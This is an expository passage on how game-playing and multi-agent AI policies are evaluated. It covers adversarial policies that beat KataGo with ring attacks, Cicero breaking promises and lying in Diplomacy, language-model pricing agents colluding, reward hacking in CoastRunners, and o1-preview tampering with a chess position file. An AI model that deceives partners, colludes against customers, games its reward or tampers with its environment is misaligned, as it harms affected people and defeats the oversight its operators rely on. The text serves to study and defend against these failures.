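The table shows the evidence for several agents from 2025 and 2026.

| Agent | Game | Evidence of strength | Evidence of exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Match against a paid champion | No reported attack |
| Generals.io agent | Generals.io | Public ladder and ratings | No reported attack |
| Fan and Farina's agents | Two-player no-limit hold'em | Match against Slumbot | Exact figures, but only in three smaller games |
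| Solly | Three-player Liar's Poker | 100 hands against two elite humans | A trained opponent won about 0.25 units a round |
| Top-rated VGC-Bench agent | Pokémon battles | Ratings and wins against an expert | A trained opponent won about 100% of games |

Solly and the Pokémon agent aren't necessarily more exploitable than the other agents here, since only their developers reported training an opponent against their own agent in the full game. Superhuman strength doesn't necessarily protect an agent from such an attack, because trained adversaries have beaten superhuman Go programs.

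## Adversaries trained against one policy, and attempts at defence

An adversarial policy is trained to beat one particular victim. It doesn't have to play well against anyone else, and the best-known examples play terribly. When a strong program loses to a player that beginners can beat, the cause must be a weakness in the program rather than a better opponent.

### Robots that lose to a fallen opponent

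Early attacks on reinforcement-learning agents changed the agent's input directly, for example by adding noise to the pixels of an image. A pedestrian can't do that to a self-driving car's camera, but can choose where to stand and how to move. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an attacker could cause similar failures just by acting strangely in the agent's view.

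Gleave and colleagues used four two-player games between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The others were a football penalty and two forms of sumo wrestling. Another team had already trained the victims by self-play against past versions of themselves, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave's team froze each victim and trained an opponent against it with PPO for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The opponent got a reward only for winning and had no access to the victim's network.

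As the blocker, this adversary won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the blocker from the original self-play training. It never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

The researchers tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would have had this effect by pairing the victims with a robot that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. In You Shall Not Pass, these opponents won less than 1% of their games, so the runner could cope with strange behaviour that nobody had optimised against it.

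They then masked the runner, which means that they replaced its information about the blocker's position with a constant.

| | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Masked runner | 78% | 1% |

A runner that couldn't see its opponent did worse against the normal blocker, but won 99% of the time against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, because physically blocking the runner would have worked even when it couldn't see its opponent.

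The attack was less successful in sumo, where a player who falls over loses. With humanoid robots, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two. The attack also did poorly against four-legged robots, and Gleave and colleagues suggest this was because they observed only 15 numbers about the opponent's position, compared with 24 for the humanoids. But a robot with four legs is presumably harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

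Gleave and colleagues also tried to defend the runner by training it further against the adversary. The adversary's win rate dropped to about 10%, but the runner no longer played well against the normal blocker. Training against a mixture of the two worked better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of its games, up from 48%. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner up. The researchers saw some progress in this, since confusing the runner was no longer enough to win, and they hoped that more rounds of training would protect against a wider range of adversaries.

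### KataGo and the ring of stones

These robots were well below human level, so their weakness may have been ordinary lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose a superhuman victim, KataGo. It was the strongest publicly available Go program and had learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

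KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The amount of search is usually measured in visits per move. A visit is one pass down the tree of possible continuations, which normally ends with the network evaluating one new position. More visits make the program stronger but slower.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, but they couldn't read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. Their method differs from ordinary self-play in three ways:

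1. The adversary plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own moves. The researchers call this victim-play.
2. The adversary also searches before each move. When it is KataGo's turn in the search tree, the program takes the move from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the adversary.
3. The victim gets stronger in stages, from early versions without search to the latest version with thousands of visits, so that the adversary can win some games early on.

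The model of KataGo in the second step is imperfect because it leaves out KataGo's own search. Including that search would have multiplied the adversary's computation by KataGo's number of visits, and the attack succeeded without it.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It led KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead on points, and then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after only about 20 GPU-days of training (one GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100, an older data-centre chip). After the researchers gave KataGo a hand-written rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

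They then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the last move, and by then it can't recover.

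This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which the researchers estimate is already much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Around the same time, the approximate best response of Timbers and colleagues won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero with 800 visits. Amateurs beat the KataGo adversary but lose to KataGo, so the three players form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

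The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it hadn't trained against. These rates are low, but a player this weak shouldn't win any games. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs, including FineArt, whose code isn't public. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in an open program and use it against a closed one.

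KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts had used it for years. Wang and colleagues found these weaknesses with a few months of targeted training, and they know of nobody who had exploited them before.

### Three defences in Go

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against KataGo with only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it then won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

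Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. The last column of the table gives the computation used to train the adversary as a share of that used to train the victim. Both amounts include the training of any earlier networks that the adversary or victim started from.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary wins | Adversary's share |
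|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
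| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first defence is the developer's training on attack positions, which by then made up a few tenths of a percent of the starting positions. This training stopped the attacks it covered, but a new adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network. KataGo was searching with 512 visits in those games, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. The adversary used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then be unable to recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

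The developer then added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's training, but the researchers beat the May 2024 network with another ring attack. That adversary won 56% of its games even at 65,536 visits, about twice the rate of the earlier ring attack on the December network. The two results come from different adversaries, and the second may have been better, so they don't show that the extra training made KataGo weaker.

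The second defence alternated between training the victim and training the adversary, much as AlphaStar's league trained main agents against exploiters. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim. After nine rounds, the victim could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

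A better test is an adversary that took no part in the rounds. The researchers trained one starting from an early version of the original attacker. That early version could beat the undefended KataGo only when KataGo used a single visit. With less than 5% of the victim's computation, the new adversary won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, again by capturing a ring. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training no longer helped. So the nine rounds protected the victim somewhat when it searched enough.

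The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained this new Go program from scratch for 563 GPU-days. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the program is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

The transformer program also won two of its three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The large share in the table reflects how little training the transformer had. The adversary's further training took about 409 GPU-days, less than the transformer's own training.

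### Why the weakness keeps coming back

Self-play may explain how the error survived. Both sides in a training game use the same network. If it rates a ring of stones as safe, neither side has a reason to attack one, so the misjudgement rarely leads to a loss and training doesn't correct it. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause, but they didn't test it by training a Go program another way.

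Another suspected cause of the weakness was the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on larger groups. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, networks with larger patches did no better, but they had learned from KataGo's old games, which made the comparison less clear. The transformer is a cleaner test. It was also defeated, so the weakness doesn't depend on convolution, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid it.

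Narrow training data can't fully explain the failures, because the defended networks did see rings in training. They learned to handle those rings but failed on others that differed in size, location or the shape of the group inside. People barely notice these differences. Anyone who has learned to capture the inner group can defend against all the ring attacks, and amateurs do so almost every time. The defended networks seem to have learned a collection of separate cases rather than this general idea.

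A comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could fix, or endlessly many. The later results suggest something in between. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an account of the three defences, KataGo's developer noted that the fresh adversary's attack and the attack on the transformer were both still ring attacks. Only the gift attack was a new kind of failure. Most of the attacks therefore exploited one bug, which nobody managed to remove even with thousands of examples of it.

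### What a defence costs the attacker

An imperfect defence can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks require enough compute. There is some evidence for this in Go. Wang and colleagues needed another 1,155 GPU-days to beat the May 2023 network in less than half of games, and the fresh adversary never made much progress against the nine-round victim at 4,096 visits.

An attacker can update an existing adversary instead of training a new one from scratch. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train, of which 3,378 had gone into the adversary for the May 2023 network. The update took the remaining 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of what KataGo's own training had used by then. A person may also be able to copy an existing attack by hand, as the researchers' Go expert did with several of these attacks.

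Defenders have to find attacks before they can train against them. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues therefore see generating varied attacks with less computation as one route to a robust program. They also suggest methods such as PSRO and DeepNash, or a victim that keeps learning while it is in use.

All three defences looked successful against the adversaries that existed when training ended, so an evaluator who reused those adversaries would have approved all three. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different kind of attack, in which the adversary learns to make small changes to what the victim observes. The researchers trained six defended agents and tried 432 settings of the attack on each. The strongest 5% of settings for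 one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% for another, so an evaluator has to tune the attack again for every policy.

The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so their results don't show whether current versions of KataGo still lose in this way. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) provides newer evidence from Legends of Code and Magic, a card game for programs. Agents that were closely matched head to head were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The researchers attribute the difference to their search method, though they trained only one such opponent for each agent.

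### Attacks through partners and bystanders

In a zero-sum game, an adversary can make the victim lose only by winning. When players can gain or lose together, it can also hurt the victim by lowering everyone's score, including its own. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows this in a coin-collecting game. An ordinary adversary brought every victim's score down to zero by collecting no coins itself, so we learn nothing about the victims from those scores.

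The remedy is to allow only adversaries whose behaviour would make sense with some possible partner. One such adversary still reduced a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6 by moving counterclockwise, a reasonable way to play that did not fit the agent's habits. Here, searching for the worst reasonable partner revealed another failure caused by private conventions.

An attacker may not need to take part in the victim's task. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot shared a simulated street with a pedestrian, and neither could cross the road, so the pedestrian could affect the robot only by being visible. One trained pedestrian learned to make the robot freeze by loitering around a corner. The attack worked even though the robot's observations were accurate, complete and only a few numbers long, so simple inputs do not by themselves prevent such attacks.

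*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to settings with several parties. The attackers controlled neutral agents, which were on nobody's side and had no role in the victims' task. Since these agents couldn't see the victims' rewards, the researchers rewarded them for damaging the victims and delaying the victims' task. A second network estimated this reward from the neutral agents' partial view of the scene.

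In the reported experiments, the attack cut the victims' win rate by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II battle maps. In a driving simulator, it cut success by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. It worked better with more attackers and when the victims' task was harder. But training took millions of simulated episodes with all other agents' policies fixed, so a real attacker would need a good simulator and an exact or close copy of the victims' policies. Even so, a test that uses adversaries only as opponents would miss this kind of attack.

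### Certified bounds

A new attack may break a defence that survived earlier ones. A certificate is meant to rule this out with a proof that the policy's average reward can't fall below a certain number, whatever an attacker does within stated limits.

Most certificates for learned policies cover small changes to observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several methods. The earliest it describes, from 2020, calculates the lowest value each action could have if the true observation lay anywhere within a small distance of the one received, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Many later methods use smoothing, which adds random noise to each observation before the policy acts on it.

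Smoothing adds noise to the policy's observations, which partly hides an attacker's small shift. Suppose the observation is a single number, the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can shift the number by 0.5. The distributions of the noisy observation with and without the shift overlap by about 80%, so the shift can't change any action's probability by more than 0.2. If the policy makes one decision, with pay-offs between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.8, the attacker can't push that average below 0.6. With a shift of 2, the guaranteed minimum is only about 0.12.

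For longer tasks, the attacker has a budget for the whole episode:

(Σ over t of ‖δₜ‖ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

Here δₜ is the change to the observation at step t, ‖δₜ‖ is its size (measured with the same p), and ε is the budget. Li, Panda and Xiang extend the guarantee from the average reward to a measure that also penalises variation in the reward. They found that training a policy to avoid risk raised its certified bound up to a point, beyond which the policy became so cautious that the bound fell.

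These proofs assume that the attacker changes the policy's observations while the true state stays the same. They would not have ruled out the attacks on KataGo, which received the correct board position and lost to legal moves. The equivalent certificate for an opponent who can choose any legal move would be an exact best response, which nobody can compute in Go.

### Robustness and ordinary performance

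A defended policy may also play worse when nobody attacks it. The nine-round Go victim lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it started from, with 4,096 visits each. KataGo's developer had used far fewer attack positions, partly to avoid weakening its normal play.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured the trade-off between performance and robustness on four simulated robots that have to move forward. They compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker they could find, which again made small changes to the robot's observations. The table shows average rewards.

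| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training made every robot far less fragile, but reduced the normal reward by between about a third and three quarters. The defended policy earns a higher average reward than the undefended one only if attacks occur in more than 74% of episodes for the half-cheetah, or 44% for the ant. Few robots will face attacks that often, so whether to defend them depends on how bad a single failure would be.

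The researchers argue that this trade-off is avoidable. In their setting, the attacker can't make changes large enough to alter which action is best, so a policy exists that does as well as possible both with and without an attack. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't find it, because a very strong adversary creates many points where no small change to the policy helps, and learning stops at one of them. The researchers instead adjust the adversary's strength during training, and they report that this consistently did better.

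Defences that clean up a policy's observations without changing the policy can also backfire. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of attacks and defences on a lunar-landing game and a highway simulator. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop, while averaging the last few observations worked consistently well.

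## Winning by means the designers did not want

The attacks on KataGo and the simulated robots made a policy lose. A policy can also do harm while it wins, and exploitability doesn't capture this because it measures only how much opponents can gain against the policy. Harmful behavior can even lower exploitability. A policy that bluffs well, or that punishes a competitor for cutting prices, is harder to exploit than one that doesn't.

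### Why good players bluff

In Kuhn's three-card poker, bluffing with the low card earns the responder no more than passing would against an equilibrium opener. Its benefit is that the responder wins more with strong hands. When the responder bets the high card against the middle card, the opener sometimes calls, but only because the bet might be a bluff. The responder therefore wins an average of 4/3 in these hands, instead of the 1 it would win if it never bluffed. So training a policy to win a game like this also teaches it to mislead opponents, even though nobody rewards deception itself. DeepNash learned to bluff in Stratego in the same way.

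Bluffing in poker harms nobody because the players have accepted rules that allow it. But when a policy negotiates in ordinary language, deception can harm the people who rely on what it tells them.

### Cicero's promises

In the full version of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and nothing binds them to what they agree. Meta's Cicero (2022) was the first agent to reach human level at this version. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, explain how they tied its messages to its moves:

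1. A planning module predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, then chooses a move for Cicero. Like Diplodocus, it stays close to human play.
2. The module also chooses a move for the person Cicero is writing to. Among the moves that this person seems likely to make, it picks the one that is best for Cicero.
3. A language model writes a message that fits both moves. It learned to do this from 12.9 million messages in human games, after another model had labelled each message with the moves it implied.
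4. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the planned moves, or would lower Cicero's expected result.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league, where nobody told its opponents that they were playing a program. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made its dialogue "largely honest and helpful". According to the forum post *Human level full press Diplomacy some bare facts*, Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on Cicero, suggested that it had become more honest over time, as strong human players do.

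The design still leaves gaps. Cicero recomputes its plan after every message, so a promise that matched the plan when it was made may not match it when the turn ends. The planning module chooses moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model works from a prediction of what people would do, so a promise about next year isn't tied to any decision. The filter for contradictions caught only 65% of contradictions in a test on 1,013 messages. The last filter can also remove a message because the message would reveal an attack.

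*AI Deception* (2023) disputes the claim that Cicero was honest, using examples from its games. In one, Cicero made a commitment that, according to the paper, it never intended to keep. In another, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. After its servers failed for ten minutes, it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. These examples show that the controls failed, but not how often. Bakhtin and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that Cicero's messages occasionally contradicted its plans.

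In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often players made the moves they had promised in 24 new games between Cicero and people who knew that some of their opponents were programs. They used a program to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the moves the sender then made. Cicero won 20 of the games.

| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share |
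|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Human | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human | Human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than human players did, but it sent about twice as many messages, so it broke nearly as many per game (1.3, compared with 1.4 for a human player). The detector used to flag broken commitments is also unreliable. Only about half of the commitments it flagged were broken, and it missed nearly a third of the broken ones. It can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan, and it misses betrayed alliances when nobody had promised a specific move.

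People judged Cicero more harshly than the detector did. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five in messages between people. They also reported lying more often to Cicero (about 5% of their messages) than to each other (2%).

I think the developers' claim is roughly right for what they controlled, which was whether a message matched Cicero's plan at the time it was sent. But a partner cares whether the agreement holds, and by that standard Cicero was about as unreliable as a human player. Dishonesty probably wasn't why it won. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other, the best form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres over random messages, a difference that may be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Stricter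 honesty might therefore have hurt Cicero's results only slightly.

### High prices without an agreement

Tacit collusion means that firms keep prices above the competitive level without ever agreeing to do so. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at it by themselves. Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, over and over. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

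q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Each unit costs 1 to make, so its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The formula gives these profits for a single period:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (equilibrium of a single round) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly price) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| First firm cuts to 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

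The firms' combined profit is highest when both charge 1.92, but each can gain by cutting its price. High prices are stable only if a cut today leads to lower profits later.

Each firm used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every situation. The situation s is the pair of prices from the previous period, and the action a is one of 15 prices. After each period, the program updates one entry:

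Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [profit + 0.95 × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the new situation, α is the learning rate, and 0.95 is the weight on future profits. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly often choose the one with the highest value. They have no information about the market and can't communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

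Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, it was between 70% and 90%. With three firms it was 64%, and with four 56%.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one program in each trained pair to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by dropping its price by about 13%, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. Over 95% of such cuts were unprofitable overall. When the programs had no memory, and so couldn't punish a cut, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

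An exploitability test would reveal little wrong with these policies. In about half of the sessions with one representative setting, each program was playing a best response to the other. The average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2%, so even a very clever competitor could gain little by deviating. The test doesn't count the customers' losses, because customers aren't players in the game.

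### Would it happen in a real market?

Learning took about 850,000 periods with mid-range settings, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains part of the delay. While a competitor is still choosing prices at random, it doesn't punish price cuts, so there is no reason to keep prices high. But the paper also reports that, in a subset of runs, more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster than Q-learning.

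*Artificial Collusion* objects that the original result also needs too much coordination. Competitors must commit to the same algorithm, settings and set of prices, and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperformed that algorithm. Firms would practically need a cartel agreement for this. Calvano and colleagues found something similar: when they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain then rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

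Whether pricing programs collude also depends on the algorithm. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the price it has just tried. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a proof that collusion doesn't occur if the programs update the values of all prices together. According to the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning programs that explore enough don't collude either, and there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

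Some high prices may also be mistakes. Two pricing programs may stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Economists call this collusion spurious because no threat of punishment sustains it, though customers pay the same as they would if one did. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning firms lock in high prices once experimentation ends, and a lower limit on the probability that this happens. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that even reasonable algorithms can reach high prices without threats, because deploying an algorithm commits a firm to a way of responding. A regulator who looks only for punishment could miss these high prices.

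Evidence from actual markets is harder to interpret because outside researchers usually can't inspect the pricing software and have to infer its behaviour from prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* cites a study of German petrol stations as evidence of collusion after such software became widely available in 2017.

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not suggest collusion. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level.

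Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect. One version told the agents not to undermine profitability, while another mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but profits came close to the monopoly level with the first. The agents' written plans partly explain this. When the researchers went back to an early point in a run and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices.

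Fish and colleagues report in their August 2026 version that their GPT-4 result also holds with the newer GPT-5.2 and when the firms use different kinds of pricing agent. Neves and Bussmann, writing in Stanford Computational Antitrust, also found prices above the competitive level with language-model agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use nearly identical agents in very simple markets, while real firms differ in their models, instructions and information. The size of the effect in a real market is therefore still unknown, but slow learning is no longer a good reason to dismiss it.

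Agents that can talk to each other may collude explicitly. In the simulated auction of *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on prices. Unlike tacit collusion, this leaves messages that an investigator can read.

### Loopholes in the reward and the rules

Bluffing and high prices are good strategies in games that the designers described correctly. In other cases, the policy learns to exploit a mistake in the reward or the simulator.

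The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI used this score as the reward and assumed it would reflect success in the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

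DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, a bonus for steps towards the real goal. Such a bonus can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that each position has a progress score and the bonus equals the change in that score. If the agent goes from a score of 3 to 5 and back to 3, it receives +2 and then −2, so the total bonus for a complete circle is zero (ignoring any discount on later rewards).

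Careful design can't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a policy can lead to outcome A, B or C. Their true values are 0, 1 and 3, but the training rewards are 0, 2 and 3. Both rank C best and A worst. A policy that leads to A and C equally often has a true value of 1.5 and a training reward of 1.5. A policy that always leads to B has a true value of 1 and a training reward of 2, so switching to it raises the training reward but lowers the true value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that when policies can randomise freely, such a switch exists for any two reward functions that rank policies differently, unless one of them is constant.

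Mistakes in a simulator can also let agents win by means the designers did not want. In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the walls, because the simulator let agents move a box while standing on it. The hiders had to lock the boxes in place to stop them. In self-play, each side has to account for loopholes that help the other, because a policy that ignores them is easier to exploit.

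A language model may also be able to reach the software that runs the game. In early 2025, Palisade Research gave several models access to a computer's command line and asked them to beat the chess engine Stockfish. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tampered with the file that stored the position. Calculating exploitability in chess would not cover this tampering, because it isn't a move under the rules of chess.

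### Measuring what the score leaves out

Evaluators can record what happens to people who aren't players. In the pricing game, a profit gain of 85% corresponds to both firms charging just under 1.77. By the standard measure of buyers' benefit for this kind of demand, customers then lose about 0.26 per period compared with competition, while the two firms together gain about 0.19. This measure works whether the high price comes from threats or from a failure to experiment. It requires an estimate of the competitive price, which is easy to get in a simulator but difficult in a real market.

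Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of its industry. Forcing a competitor to cut its price would show whether the algorithm punishes competitors. The test should run long enough for the algorithm to adapt to its new partners, since rematched pairs of algorithms looked fairly competitive at first. For language models, the test should also cover several wordings of the instructions, including the one the firm uses.

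To measure honesty, an evaluator needs a record of the agent's plan when it sends each message, as well as its final move. If the message contradicts the plan, the agent has misled its partner from the start. If the plan changes later, the evaluator can check whether the agent told the partner. Many policies have no explicit plan to record, so for those the evaluator can only compare promises with moves. People should check a sample of the results by hand, given how often the detector for Diplomacy was wrong. The evaluator should also report broken promises per game as well as per message, because an agent can lower its rate per message by sending more messages.

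The simplest check for loopholes is to measure the intended result separately from the reward. Counting finished races would have shown immediately that the boat wasn't finishing. Evaluators can also change a detail that shouldn't matter to a policy that has learned the intended task. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end learned to run to the end, and kept doing so when the coin was moved. In the boat race, evaluators could stop the targets from reappearing. If a policy's score collapses after such a change, evaluators should watch its games to see what it had been doing.

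## Finding rare failures and choosing which policy to release

Moving the coin in CoinRun exposes a failure because the evaluator already suspects what the agent has learned, but some failures are so rare that nobody suspects them. A policy may play well in 9,999 games and fail badly in the next one. That failure rate is acceptable in a game app, but at the same rate, a fleet of cars making 10,000 trips a day would crash about once a day.

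### What a clean record shows

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each game, independently of the other games. The probability of n games without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n games without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient had in a trial.

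A thousand games without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million games. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. To show with 95% confidence that its car crashes less than once every 100 million miles, the company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a crash.

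The bound assumes that the test games are a random sample of the games the policy will play once deployed. Opponents who adapt break this assumption. For example, no number of failure-free games against ordinary players could have ruled out the attacks on KataGo, because the attacks changed p. New maps, new rules or a different group of players can also change p.

The evaluator also has to fix the number of games in advance and count all of them. A developer who starts again after every failure will eventually see 1,000 clean games in a row, even from a bad policy. If the policy fails once in 200 games, this takes about 30,000 games on average. Testing many policies causes a similar problem. If 50 policies each fail in 0.3% of games, on average two or three will get through 1,000 games without a failure, even though they are no safer than the rest.

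### Learning where to look from weaker versions

An evaluator who knew which situations a policy handles worst could start every test there. But a good policy fails so rarely that it provides almost no examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues got their examples from earlier versions of the same policy, which had failed often during training:

1. For each training episode, record the starting conditions, how far training had progressed, how much randomness the policy was using, and whether it failed.
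2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure from the other records.
3. Draw 1,000 or more random starting conditions and pick the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Run the finished policy from there. If it succeeds, go back to step 3.

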